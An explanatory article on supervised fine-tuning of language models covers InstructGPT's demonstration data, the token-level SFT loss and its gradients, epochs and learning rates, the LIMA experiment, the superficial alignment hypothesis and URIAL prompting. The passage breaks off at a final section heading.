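# Supervised fine-tuning on human-written demonstrations: what it teaches an assistant and what its loss cannot measure

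## From a text predictor to an assistant

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is a stage in the training of AI assistants such as ChatGPT. Developers take a language model that can continue almost any piece of text and train it further on examples of requests with suitable responses. In the classic form, people write those responses. The stage is much shorter and costs much less than the training before it. Afterward, the model usually answers a request instead of adding more text to it.

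Language models handle text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given some text, a model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The LLaMA models, for example, have a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024, *RLHF Deciphered*). After the words "She poured milk into her", a model might give "coffee" a probability of 0.4 and "tea" 0.2, and divide the rest among thousands of other tokens (these figures are invented). To generate text, a program draws one token according to the probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. The probability of a passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed from the text before it. If the first token has probability 0.4 and the second 0.5, the pair has probability 0.2.

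The first and by far the largest part of training is pretraining. It adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so that the model gives higher probability to the tokens that come next in a huge collection of text, mostly from the web. A model with only this training is called a base model. A well-known example is GPT-3, which OpenAI introduced in 2020 and whose largest version has 175 billion parameters. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, calls everything after pretraining "post-training", and SFT is normally its first step.

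### A request as text to continue

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, asked GPT-3 in French for a short story about a frog who travels through time to ancient Greece. Instead of a story, GPT-3 produced three more requests for stories: one about a child curious about the games of the gods, one about a young man's adventure in a distant age, and one about a schoolchild with an imaginary friend. The researchers chose this request to illustrate the behaviour, but they did not choose among several outputs.

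A pretrained model that responds to a request with another request is still doing what it was trained to do. On the web, a line that asks for a short story may well appear in a list of writing exercises, where the next line is another exercise. Jan Leike, then head of alignment research at OpenAI, gave the same explanation in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022) for how GPT-3 handled a request to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old. He said GPT-3 is "trying to guess a pattern if this was text on a random webpage."

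Other web pages print an exercise and then a story that someone wrote for it, so the story is a possible continuation too. Which of the two appears depends on the probability the model assigns to each. When Ouyang and colleagues asked GPT-3 what a list in a short computer program was for, the output they published was four multiple-choice options with no answer marked. They report that GPT-3 answers this question about half the time. The base model can therefore answer, at least for questions like this one, but it does so unreliably.

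Users of GPT-3 learned to make an answer more likely by typing a few questions with their answers before the real question. This is called a few-shot prompt. Finding text that worked well took some skill. Two OpenAI researchers, Ryan Lowe and Diogo Almeida, held a contest, which Almeida won, in which each spent an hour looking for the opening text that would best get GPT-3 to follow instructions. SFT changes the model's parameters to make an answer likely without that opening text, so a user can type just the request.

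Pretraining teaches a model to capture the statistics of text, but users have their own goals. Chaudhari and colleagues call this an objective mismatch. For many requests, developers can't train a model directly on the user's goal because nobody can write it down as a quantity to maximise. Their example is a request for something funny. Developers therefore convey what a good response is indirectly, mainly by having people write good responses or judge responses that a model has written.

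### Demonstrations, comparisons and rewards

A demonstration is a request paired with a response that someone wrote or chose to show how the assistant should answer. Here is an invented one. The request reads: "My tomato seedlings have gone tall and floppy on the windowsill. What should I do?" The person writing the demonstration supplies this response:

> They aren't getting enough light. Move them to your brightest window, or hang a lamp a few inches above them and leave it on for about 14 hours a day. When you repot them, bury the stem up to the lowest leaves. Tomatoes grow roots from the buried stem, which steadies the plant.

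That is the whole demonstration. It contains no grade and no list of the rules the writer followed, although the writer decided to answer at once without asking for details, begin with the cause, use plain prose, and stop after four sentences. SFT trains the base model on thousands of such pairs. The model still learns by next-token prediction, and the loss (the quantity that training reduces) depends on the probability the model gave to each token the person wrote. After enough examples, a response becomes the likely continuation of a request, even when that request is not in the examples.

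Comparison data are human judgements about which of two or more responses to a request is better. For the seedlings request, a model might write four replies and a person would rank them. Developers use many such judgements to train a reward model, a second model that takes in a request and a response and returns a single number, higher for responses that people would probably prefer. In reinforcement learning (RL), the assistant model then writes its own responses, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more probable. The combination of human comparisons, a reward model and RL is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

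Chaudhari and colleagues use article summaries to contrast SFT with RLHF. SFT trains a model to imitate good summaries, without anyone having to define what makes them good. RLHF tries to infer the standard behind people's judgements, then trains the model against that estimate. Unlike SFT, RLHF assumes that a numerical score can express what users want and that a model can learn to approximate that score.

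### The InstructGPT project

OpenAI combined these pieces in what became the usual order when it built InstructGPT, a set of models based on GPT-3 and announced in January 2022: SFT on demonstrations, then a reward model trained on comparisons, then RL. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors through the freelance marketplace Upwork and the data-labelling company Scale AI. These labelers wrote the demonstrations, ranked model outputs, and carried out the main evaluations.

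The project first needed requests. GPT-3 customers seldom typed plain instructions, since these did not work well, so the labelers had to invent them. They wrote arbitrary tasks, with variety as the only requirement; instructions with several worked examples attached, such as "Give the sentiment for a tweet" followed by tweets and their labels; and requests based on uses that companies had described when they applied for access to GPT-3. OpenAI trained a first model by SFT on this material and in early 2021 opened it to customers on the Playground, a web page for trying out models. What customers typed there became the second source of requests. The team capped the number from any one user at 200, removed personal information, and never used the same customer's requests for both training and testing.

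| Training step | What people supplied | Requests from labelers | Requests from customers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | a written response | 11,295 | 1,430 | 12,725 |
| Reward model | a ranking of 4 to 9 responses | 6,623 | 26,584 | 33,207 |
| RL | nothing further | 0 | 31,144 | 31,144 |

Labelers therefore wrote about 89% of the requests behind the demonstrations, and customers' requests dominate only in the later steps. There were also fewer distinct tasks than the figure of nearly 13,000 suggests, because the team made several training examples out of one instruction by attaching different sets of worked examples to it. Most of the demonstrations were short. For labelers' requests, the median response was 18 tokens long, and a single word such as "Positive" could be a complete demonstration. For customers' requests, the median was 39 tokens, so the tomato reply above is long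 by comparison.

OpenAI chose the labelers with a four-part screening test. Candidates flagged text that might cause strong negative feelings and ranked several model outputs, and the researchers measured how often they agreed with the candidates on each task. Candidates also wrote demonstrations for a small set of delicate requests, which the researchers graded from 1 to 7. Finally, they reported the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognise sensitive speech. The soft cutoffs were 75% agreement on flagging and ranking, and a grade of 6 for the demonstrations. Only the demonstrations tested writing, and they tested tact on difficult subjects more than expertise in any field.

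Those who passed were onboarded, received written instructions for each task, and could ask the researchers questions in a shared chat room. The instructions changed during the project. OpenAI asked labelers to infer what the person making a request had intended and to skip requests whose purpose was very unclear. When producing training data, labelers were to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. OpenAI reversed that order for the final evaluations, so the finished models were judged by different priorities from those that had shaped the demonstrations. OpenAI also warned evaluators about rambling answers and told them to decide borderline cases by asking which output they would rather receive from a customer assistant who was trying to help them.

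Ranking four responses to a request yields six pairwise comparisons, and ranking nine yields 36. Labelers agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons. The researchers trained the reward model on these pairs, then shifted its scale so that the labelers' own demonstrations scored zero on average. A response could therefore score above the average demonstration, which matters in the RL step because the model can produce responses that no labeler wrote.

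The SFT model, trained on 12,725 mostly brief demonstrations, influenced every later step. It generated most of the responses that the labelers ranked, and both the reward model and the RL started from it. During RL, a penalty grew as the new model's token probabilities moved away from the SFT model's, to guard against responses that exploit flaws in the reward model.

SFT took far less compute than pretraining. Ouyang and colleagues report that pretraining the largest GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days, SFT 4.9 and RL 60, so SFT used roughly 0.13% as much compute as pretraining. A petaflop/s-day is the work a machine does in a day at a thousand trillion operations per second. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) argues from such proportions that this later training mostly "unlocks" capabilities GPT-3 already had, since so little training has limited room to teach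 new ones. This argument relies only on the amount of training, so it doesn't establish what a given set of demonstrations adds.

The FLAN and T0 projects, both from 2021, fine-tuned models on instructions before OpenAI did. They took existing public datasets for tasks such as classification, translation and question answering, put an instruction in front of each item, and trained on the result. Models trained this way got better at tasks outside the training set. But the answers came from research datasets, which tend to cover tasks that a program can mark automatically. Classification and question answering made up only about 18% of requests from OpenAI's customers, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. Few public datasets covered that kind of open-ended work, so OpenAI paid people to write demonstrations of it.

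### The order of training since InstructGPT

Developers don't have to begin with demonstrations. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero by RL directly from a base model, on tasks whose results a program can check. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) reports that the model's outputs included passages of self-checking but were hard to read and mixed languages. For the next version, DeepSeek-R1, the company brought back example data and SFT to fix these problems.

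SFT followed by RL is still the normal sequence. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) calls it the standard paradigm, with a final stage of learning from a teacher model. The RL stage has grown much longer, and a good deal of it now uses a checking program, such as a set of software tests, instead of a reward model. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, says that SFT teaches form, training on preferences teaches taste, and RL against a checking program teaches judgment.

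Some developers think SFT teaches more than the form of a response. In *Rufus-Air*, Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe an Amazon model that goes through seven RL stages after SFT, and they regard SFT as the stage that builds broad capabilities for RL to refine. On the 2025 problems of AIME, an American mathematics competition, the model scored 90.8% straight after SFT and 88.3% at the end of the pipeline. However, its nine million SFT examples came from public datasets, and other models had written many of the responses. *ZGCM-1* (2026), on a model for mathematics and web search, gives SFT the smaller role of establishing the ways the model responds and attributes the gains in mathematics and code to RL.

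## How the training loss works on a demonstration

Developers run much the same computation for SFT. A program converts a demonstration into a single sequence of tokens, runs the model on it, and adjusts the parameters to make the human-written response more probable.

### Laying out the demonstration

A base model reads a single stream of text, so the program has to mark where the request ends and the response begins. It does this with a chat template, which puts fixed marker tokens around each part. Wang, Ivison and colleagues (2023), in *How Far Can Camels Go?*, fine-tuned LLaMA models on a dozen public instruction datasets and formatted all the data with one template: a marker that opens the user's turn, the request, a marker that opens the assistant's turn, the response, and an end marker. The model learns to predict the end marker after the last word of a response. When the assistant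 later generates that token, the software stops the model and waits for the user. Longer conversations go into the same stream, with the earlier turns as context for the later ones.

The loss normally excludes the prompt, a practice known as prompt masking. The prompt then affects training only as context, because the model computes the probability of each response token from everything before it. To train the chat model in *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023), Meta joined prompts and answers end to end to fill sequences of 4,096 tokens, put a special token between each prompt and its answer, and set the loss on the prompt tokens to zero. Masking can exclude most of the text from the loss. In FLAN V2, one of the datasets that Wang and colleagues used, the average prompt is more than eleven times as long as the average response, so without a mask the model would mostly be trained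 to write prompts.

Masking is the default, but the evidence for it is mixed. Huerta-Enochian and Ko (2024), in *Instruction Fine-Tuning*, multiplied the loss on prompt tokens by a weight, where 0 means full masking and 1 means that prompt and response count equally. On data with short responses, weights between 0.01 and 0.5 gave better results on multiple-choice and short-answer tests, and weights near 1 gave better results on tests that require long answers. *Improving Multilingual Math Reasoning for African Languages* (2025) compares two runs that differ only in the mask, each on 30,000 synthetic examples. The average score was 38.7 with masking and 39.4 without it, and the gap was wider (29.7 against 31.8) when English and French were excluded. Training on prompt text may help when the responses are short or the model has seen little of the language. *Instruction Tuning With Loss Over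 Instructions* (2024) includes the request's words in the loss but still leaves out the template's markers.

### Computing the loss

During SFT, the model predicts each token of a response from the tokens the person wrote before it, even if the model would have chosen different ones. For example, it predicts the third token from the person's first two. This method is called teacher forcing. The model generates no text during a training step, but in use it has to continue from its own output, including any mistakes.

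Since the program has the whole response from the start, the model can make all its predictions in one pass. A causal mask, which is separate from the prompt mask, limits each prediction to the tokens before it. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) uses these two features to analyse SFT one token at a time.

Call the request x and the tokens of the written response y₁ to yₙ. Woodward, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory*, write the product of the token probabilities as

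p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(yₙ | x, y₁ … yₙ₋₁)

The SFT loss is minus the logarithm of that product. A logarithm turns a product into a sum, so every token has its own separate cost:

loss = −Σₜ ln p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

The loss on a token is zero if the model assigned it a probability of 1, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. With natural logarithms, the loss is measured in nats.

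Suppose a terse writer had answered the request about tomato seedlings with just "More light", and suppose each word is one token. With invented probabilities, the costs are:

| Written token | Probability from the model | Cost (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| "More" | 0.5 | 0.693 |
| "light" | 0.8 | 0.223 |
| end marker | 0.1 | 2.303 |

The sum is 3.219 nats and the mean is 1.073. Perplexity is the exponential of the mean, about 2.9, which is what a model would score if it chose among 2.9 equally likely tokens at each step. Over 70% of the loss comes from the end marker, because pretraining on web text gives the model little evidence that the reply will stop after two words. If training raised the end marker's probability to 0.5 and changed nothing else, perplexity would fall to about 1.7.

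### From the loss to a change in the model

The last thing the model computes at each position is a number for every token in the vocabulary, called a logit. A formula called softmax turns logits into probabilities. If zₖ is the logit of token k, then

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

If the person wrote token i, the cost at that position is therefore

−ln pᵢ = −zᵢ + ln Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Training uses the slope of this loss with respect to each logit. The second term has slope exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ), which is pₖ. The first term adds −1 only for the written token. So the slope is pᵢ − 1 for the written token and pₖ for every other token. Training moves each logit against its slope, so the written token's logit goes up in proportion to 1 − pᵢ, and every other logit goes down in proportion to its own probability.

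*Preserving Diversity in Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with a four-token vocabulary. The model assigns the tokens probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the person wrote the third. The loss pushes the four logits by −0.4, −0.3, +0.8 and −0.1, which add up to zero. Applied in full, these pushes would raise the third token's probability from 0.20 to about 0.43 and lower the first's from 0.40 to about 0.26. Real training steps are far smaller, and they change the parameters that produce the logits. The model uses the same parameters for all text, so a step on one demonstration also shifts its predictions for other requests.

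The loss pushes a demonstration token's probability up more strongly when the model gave that token a lower probability. In the seedlings example, the upward push is 0.9 for the end marker, 0.5 for "More" and 0.2 for "light". This is sensible when the model ought to learn the unlikely token, but a typing error gets the same push as a correct technical term if the model gave them the same probability.

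The loss pushes down mostly on good alternatives, because those are the tokens to which the model already gave high probability. Li and colleagues use the sentence "I like coffee", where training on "coffee" also lowers the probability of "tea". If the model gave "coffee" a probability of 0.4 and "tea" 0.2, then "tea" receives a third of the total downward push, while a nonsense word with a probability of one in a million hardly changes. They also point out that the slope of the loss reaches zero only when the written token has a probability of 1 and every other token has 0, and they propose a different loss for that reason.

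*A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design* (Xie, Ban and colleagues, 2026) describes the same fact as a choice of target. At each position in a single demonstration, the target in standard SFT puts all the probability on the written token, as if no other continuation were correct. But in a large enough collection, other people write "tea" in the same place, which raises its probability again, so the result depends on how often people write each continuation.

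### The lowest loss a model can reach

Imagine that a great many people respond to the same request, and let q(y) be the share of them who write response y. The model gives that response probability p(y). Averaged over the writers, the loss is

average loss = −Σ q(y) ln p(y)

where the sum runs over all possible responses. Adding and subtracting Σ q(y) ln q(y) splits it in two:

average loss = −Σ q(y) ln q(y) + Σ q(y) ln [q(y) / p(y)]

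The left-hand sum is the entropy of the writers' responses, which measures how much they vary. It doesn't contain p, so training can't change it. The right-hand sum is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from the writers to the model. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the model gives each response a probability equal to the share of writers who produce it. SFT can lower this average only by shrinking the KL divergence.

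Suppose half the writers say "Move them to your brightest window" and half say "Put them in your brightest window". A model that matches the writers perfectly gives each wording a probability of 0.5 and has a loss of ln 2, or 0.693 nats, on every demonstration. If a model instead gives the first wording 0.9 and the second 0.1, its loss is 0.105 nats on half the demonstrations and 2.303 on the other half. The average is 1.204, of which 0.511 is KL divergence. This model's advice is just as useful to a gardener, yet its loss is 74% higher. If it gave the second wording no probability, its average loss would be infinite. The loss is lowest when the model gives each response the same probability that the writers do, including responses that contain mistakes.

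This floor applies to responses the model has not trained on. Most SFT datasets have only one response per request, and a model that memorises these responses can bring the training loss close to zero. Developers therefore also compute a validation loss on demonstrations kept out of training.

The lowest achievable loss also differs between datasets, so a model with a loss of 0.4 on one dataset hasn't necessarily learned more than a model with a loss of 0.8 on another. In *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026) trained nine models on four datasets from customers of their company, Baseten. The choice of dataset accounted for 56–87% of the variance in final validation loss, while learning rate and batch size accounted for at most 7% each. They attribute the differences between datasets to the number of response tokens per example, which varied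 about twentyfold. With only four datasets, it's hard to separate the effect of length from the effect of how predictable the responses were. O'Neill et al. compare datasets by improvement over the base model instead of by raw loss.

### What enters the calculation and what stays out

At each position, the formula uses the demonstration's token and the probability the model gave it. The probabilities of other tokens matter only because all the probabilities must add up to 1. The formula doesn't include a grade, a worse response for comparison, or anything the model itself would have written. Two responses whose tokens got the same probabilities have the same loss, even if one is wrong. Developers can still influence quality by choosing which demonstrations to use, but they do this before the loss is calculated.

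A reward model's loss, by contrast, takes in both responses of a comparison. Touvron and colleagues started from this one:

loss = −ln σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

Here r is the score the reward model gives a response, and σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If the chosen response scores 2 and the rejected one scores 1, the loss is 0.313. If the scores are swapped, the loss is 1.313. Meta's annotators also marked how much better the chosen response was, and a variant of the formula requires a wider gap between the scores when the preference is strong.

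Reinforcement learning is closer to SFT than it may look. In the method that Woodward and colleagues used, the model writes a group of answers to one problem and a program marks each as right (1) or wrong (0). Each answer's log-probability is then weighted by the answer's mark minus the group's average mark. If two answers out of eight are right, those two get +0.75 and the other six get −0.25, before some rescaling. Woodward and colleagues point out that the part for the right answers has the same form as the SFT loss, with the model's own successes in place of the expert's solution. Plain SFT gives every demonstration a weight of +1 and has no negative weights.

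An experiment with wrong answers shows how little the formula depends on correctness. In *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026) took long worked solutions from another model, sorted them by whether the final answer was right, and trained the 7-billion-parameter Olmo3-7B on each set separately. After 16 passes over the data, the model trained on wrong solutions scored 40.0% on the 2024 AIME problems, against 37.3% for the one trained on right solutions. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, it scored 29.3% against 23.4%. On the 2025 AIME problems, the model trained on right solutions scored higher, by less than a point. They suggest that training on wrong solutions may have worked well because those solutions came from harder problems. I would not assume the result holds for short factual answers, where the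 error may be most of what there is to copy.

### Averaging over many demonstrations

A training step usually covers a batch of demonstrations, and there is more than one way to combine their losses. Lambert works through an example for RL losses, and the arithmetic is the same for SFT. One response has 5 tokens with a total loss of 14, and another has 10 tokens with a total of 19. The average over all tokens is 33/15, or 2.2. The average of the two responses' own means is (2.8 + 1.9)/2, or 2.35. The first method gives every token a weight of 1/15, while the second gives each token of the short response 1/10 and each token of the long one 1/20.

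In a modern dataset, response lengths differ by far more than a factor of two. If a 20-token answer shares a batch with 20,000 tokens of reasoning, per-token averaging gives the reasoning a thousand times the weight. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), on an NVIDIA model, reports that a single stage of SFT markedly reduced performance on tasks with a long input and a short output. The developers kept per-token averaging for a first stage, to build up reasoning, and added a second stage with per-conversation averaging. Performance on the short outputs recovered. The second stage also used more long documents and a smaller batch, so the change in averaging may not fully explain the recovery.

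Sometimes the weighting of tokens changes by accident. When a batch is too big for the hardware, the program splits it into smaller pieces and combines the results. *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a common bug in which the program averages the loss within each piece and then averages those averages, so a token counts for more if its piece has few response tokens. The code came from pretraining, where this is harmless because every piece has the same number of tokens. In SFT the bug affects almost every step, and fixing it gave a measurable improvement.

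### Step size and repeated passes

The learning rate sets how far the parameters move for a given slope. Touvron and colleagues started at 0.00002 and lowered it over the run, with batches of 64 and two passes through the data. O'Neill and colleagues found that about 0.00003 worked best when they trained all of a model's parameters. For LoRA, which freezes the original parameters and trains a small added set, the best rate was about 0.001 for every model from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. A rate of 0.003 was too high for some of the larger models. Of 1,008 planned runs, 38 never got below the base model's validation loss, and all 38 were LoRA runs at that rate.

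An epoch is one pass through the data. Further epochs train on the same tokens again, so probability keeps moving toward the exact wording of the demonstrations. This soon raises validation loss. In *Don't Repeat Yourself* (2026), a model fine-tuned on its own solutions to programming problems had a validation loss of 0.409 after one epoch, 0.389 after two, 0.444 after three and 0.501 after five. With 5,000 examples per dataset, O'Neill and colleagues also found that validation loss reached its minimum by about the second epoch. On the harder tasks, it then rose 40–120% by the eighth.

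The responses didn't get worse as the held-out loss rose. An AI judge built for each customer's task rated the eight-epoch models as good as the two-epoch ones or better. The logarithm in the loss may explain this. Suppose the model gives a word in the held-out response a probability of 0.3 and a synonym 0.6. After more epochs, the probabilities are 0.05 and 0.9. The loss on that word has risen from 1.2 to 3.0 nats, but the synonym is still the model's most likely output. The ability to follow other instructions did decline. On IFEval, a test of instructions that a program can check, one model fell from 0.73 at two epochs to 0.34 at eight.

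Repeating examples can greatly improve training on long reasoning. Kopiczko and colleagues held the number of updates fixed and compared many passes over a few examples with one pass over many. Olmo3-7B averaged 39% on their three tests after 32 epochs on 1,600 examples, and 17% after a single epoch on 51,200. Validation loss kept rising as the scores improved. They don't claim to know why repetition works, but part of the gain came from learning the end marker. Single-epoch models finished only 24% of their responses within the length limit, against about 89% after 32 epochs, and an unfinished response has no final answer to grade. The end marker is only one term in the summed loss for a response of several thousand tokens, which may be why models learn it so poorly in one pass. They found no more forgetting than in the single-epoch runs, whereas Baseten saw a decline on IFEval, so the number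 of epochs that does harm probably depends on the data and on what developers test.

The effect of repeating the data also depends on the learning rate. O'Neill and colleagues trained the same model twice for eight epochs, once with a learning rate that fell over the run and once with a constant one. The constant rate gave a slightly lower validation loss (0.13 versus 0.14) but a much lower score on IFEval, which tests instruction following (0.15 versus 0.39). This was a single comparison on one dataset.

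## What demonstrations teach about format and style

Every demonstration has an opening, a layout, a length, a voice and an end marker, so SFT on 1,000 demonstrations gives a model 1,000 examples of each. A fact about tomato seedlings may appear in only one demonstration. What the model learns about endings from a recipe also carries over to a letter or a summary.

A response's length depends on when the model generates the end marker. Suppose a model has a 0.25 probability of ending its response after each sentence, regardless of what it has written so far. Its responses will average four sentences. If the probability is 0.1, they will average ten. In a real model, the probability varies with the request and the text so far, but a modest change in it still has a large effect on length.

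The first few words have a similar influence, since the model conditions every later token on them. After "Here are five ways to", a list is by far the most likely continuation. Pretraining has already taught the model how to write lists, so demonstrations only need to make that opening probable.

The model also learns the writers' voice. If the writers often mention their own gardens, the model will learn to mention a garden too. The loss is lowest when the model matches the writers' proportions, so a dataset in which 30% of gardening answers are lists pushes the model towards using lists in about 30% of its gardening answers. Developers who want one consistent style have to use it consistently in the demonstrations.

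### The LIMA experiment

*LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023), a project led by researchers at Meta, is the best-known test of how few examples are enough. The researchers fine-tuned the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on exactly 1,000 demonstrations, without comparison data or RL. Most of the demonstrations came from websites where people had already written good answers for one another.

| Source | Examples | Average response (tokens) | Share of all response tokens |
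|---|---|---|---|
| Stack Exchange, science and technology | 200 | 523 | 15% |
| Stack Exchange, other subjects | 200 | 530 | 15% |
| wikiHow articles | 200 | 1,811 | 53% |
| Stories from a Reddit writing forum | 150 | 274 | 6% |
| Natural Instructions, a research dataset | 50 | 92 | 1% |
| Written by the researchers | 200 | 334 | 10% |

The last column follows from the two before it, and ignores the fact that the researchers cut texts off at 2,048 tokens.

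"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" aimed for varied requests and uniform responses. It took top answers with a score of at least 10 from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. It dropped those shorter than 1,200 characters or longer than 4,096, those in the first person, and those that referred to other answers. It also changed the usual opening of wikiHow articles, "This article", to "The following answer". The responses the researchers wrote themselves often acknowledged the question before answering it. Early experiments suggested that this consistent pattern improved the model, possibly by giving it some room to work towards an answer.

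The filters didn't remove every trace of the forums. When someone asked how to quieten a neighbour's dog, the model replied, like a forum member, that it had used an antihistamine on dogs before, which can't be true of a language model.

Zhou and colleagues trained LIMA for 15 epochs and chose a version from between the fifth and tenth epochs by reading its responses to 50 held-out requests, since perplexity didn't track quality. The main test used 300 new requests, 70 from Reddit and 230 written by a second group of the researchers. Crowd workers compared a response from LIMA with one from another model and said which was better, or that neither was significantly better. They rated LIMA's response as equal or better in 43% of comparisons with GPT-4, 46% with Anthropic's Claude, 58% with Google's Bard and 65% with DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF. These were the versions available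 in April 2023. LIMA also did better than a model the researchers had trained from the same 65-billion-parameter base on the 52,000 examples of the Alpaca dataset.

The figure for GPT-4 includes ties, so the crowd workers preferred GPT-4 in the other 57% of cases. With 300 requests, the sampling error is about six percentage points either way. The comparison with Alpaca is more informative about data, because both models started from the same base model and LIMA won with a fiftieth as many examples.

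The researchers also graded 50 of LIMA's responses themselves. They rated 25 excellent and 19 acceptable, and found that six failed to do what the request asked. For 43 of these requests, the training set contained examples in a related format, such as another letter or piece of advice. To test LIMA without such examples, they added 13 requests in unfamiliar formats to the remaining seven. Of these 20 responses, 45% were excellent and 20% failed. These rates are close to those for the first 50, although each of the 20 responses counts for five percentage points. The graders had helped to write the training data, and the paper acknowledges that the two groups of researchers were in close enough contact to share some assumptions about what to ask.

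### Diversity, quality and quantity

To find out which features of the data mattered, Zhou and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models on different datasets and had ChatGPT grade the models' responses for helpfulness from 1 to 6. They first compared a model trained on 2,000 filtered Stack Exchange answers with one trained on 2,000 wikiHow articles. The responses in both datasets were good, but the wikiHow requests were all how-to questions. The Stack Exchange model scored significantly higher. The researchers attributed this to the greater variety of Stack Exchange requests, though they noted that the two sites differ in other ways.

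Removing the filters from the Stack Exchange data lowered the score by half a point. It's hard to say how much of this drop came from worse information, because the filters selected for length and voice as well as votes. The grading scale also mixed content with layout. A response that was clear, detailed and insightful but poorly organised could get only a 5, and a 6 required headings, bullet points or numbered lists. Layout can't explain every result, though, since wikiHow articles have many headings and steps, and the model trained on them still did worse.

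Finally, the researchers increased the amount of filtered Stack Exchange data up to sixteenfold. The score stayed flat.

### Thirty dialogues and six structured answers

Each of LIMA's 1,000 demonstrations consisted of one request and one response. In ten live conversations, the model could refer back to earlier turns, but in six of them it failed to follow a request within the first three exchanges. In one published conversation, the user asked the model to turn its last answer into a fictional essay, and it returned much the same paragraphs with a few sentences added.

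The researchers then wrote ten dialogues, edited another 20 from Stack Exchange comment threads, and trained the base model again on all 1,030 examples. Failures fell from 15 in 42 turns (36%) to 1 in 46 (2%), and the share of excellent responses rose from 45.2% to 76.1%. They judged the new model significantly better in seven of ten whole conversations and equal in the other three. Thirty dialogues contain very little information about the world, so the improvement probably came from learning how one turn relates to the next. Ten conversations are a small sample, but the drop in failures is too large to be explained by luck alone.

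An appendix describes a similar effect with even fewer examples. LIMA at first did poorly on requests that specified the parts of an answer. When asked for a coffee-shop marketing plan with five named elements, it wrote an executive summary that listed different ones. The researchers then added six demonstrations with similar constraints, such as a product page with three required sections. After that, the model wrote the marketing plan under the five requested headings, although none of the six examples was a marketing plan. The researchers tried only a few such requests, published two, and did not report how many succeeded.

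### The superficial alignment hypothesis

Zhou and colleagues explained these results with their "superficial alignment hypothesis". According to this hypothesis, a model acquires almost all of its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and alignment, meaning SFT and the other training that makes it an assistant, teaches it which "subdistribution of formats" to use with people. A base model can continue a quiz, a forum joke, a textbook or a patient explanation, and on this view SFT makes the patient explanation its normal choice.

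If the hypothesis is true, a small set of examples should be enough, and LIMA supports this prediction for open-ended requests that people judge by preference. But its results could also be explained by the examples teaching a modest skill quickly, or by the judges overlooking what the model still can't do.

*The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) gives more direct evidence. They had the chat version of Llama-2-7B answer 1,000 requests, always taking its most probable token. At every position, they gave the base model the same preceding text and checked how highly it ranked the chat model's token. That token was the base model's first choice at 77.7% of positions and among its top three at 92.2%. The tokens that the base model ranked lower were mostly stylistic, such as "Thank", "However", "Here" and the beginnings of apologies. In an answer about a dog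 breed, the breed's name and size were also the base model's first choices. Two models trained with SFT but without RL gave similar results.

The differences were largest at the start of a response and shrank as it went on. The base model could produce the dog-breed answer fluently once given the opening words "Thank you for asking! The".

These percentages probably make the base model look more capable than it is. At each position it received everything the chat model had written up to that point. By the fiftieth token, that text had already begun an answer and established its layout and line of argument, so the base model only had to continue it. A small share of changed tokens can also make a large difference to the content. In a response of 250 tokens, 7.8% is about 20 tokens, and any one of them could be the digit that determines whether a sum is right.

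### Prompting a base model instead of tuning it

If SFT mostly selects a format, a prompt should be able to do the same job. Lin and colleagues wrote one, called URIAL, which consists of general instructions and three example answers, about 1,000 tokens in all. Each answer follows the habits of ChatGPT: it takes up the question in a friendly way, sets out numbered points where they suit the subject, and ends with a short summary. The researchers put this text in front of every request and left the model's parameters alone. GPT-4 and ChatGPT then scored the responses from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, clarity, factuality, depth, engagement and safety. These are the averages:

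| Base model | Request in a simple template | With URIAL | Tuned version of the same model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 |
| Mistral-7B | – | 4.63 | 4.44 |
| Llama-2-70B | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 |

With one example, about renewable energy, Llama-2-70B still scored 4.62. When Llama-2-7B was given ordinary examples in a plain style, its responses averaged 87 words and scored 3.32 for helpfulness. With URIAL, they averaged 200 words and scored 4.22. URIAL adds instructions as well as restyling the examples, so style may not account for the whole difference, but the model clearly copied the examples' length and manner.

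When prompted with URIAL, Mistral-7B correctly answered that Facebook's parent company had changed its name, but the version its developers had tuned by SFT answered that it had not. Lin and colleagues suggest that SFT can make a model forget facts. If so, SFT changes more than style, although a single question is weak evidence.

URIAL's developers don't recommend it as a replacement for tuning in coding, mathematics or tasks where the model acts as an agent. Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025) later measured the gap in mathematics in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, Llama-2-7B solved 3.7% as a base model, 4.9% with URIAL, 5.8% after SFT on the LIMA data, and 23.0% in its official chat version.

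### When judges prefer the wrong answer

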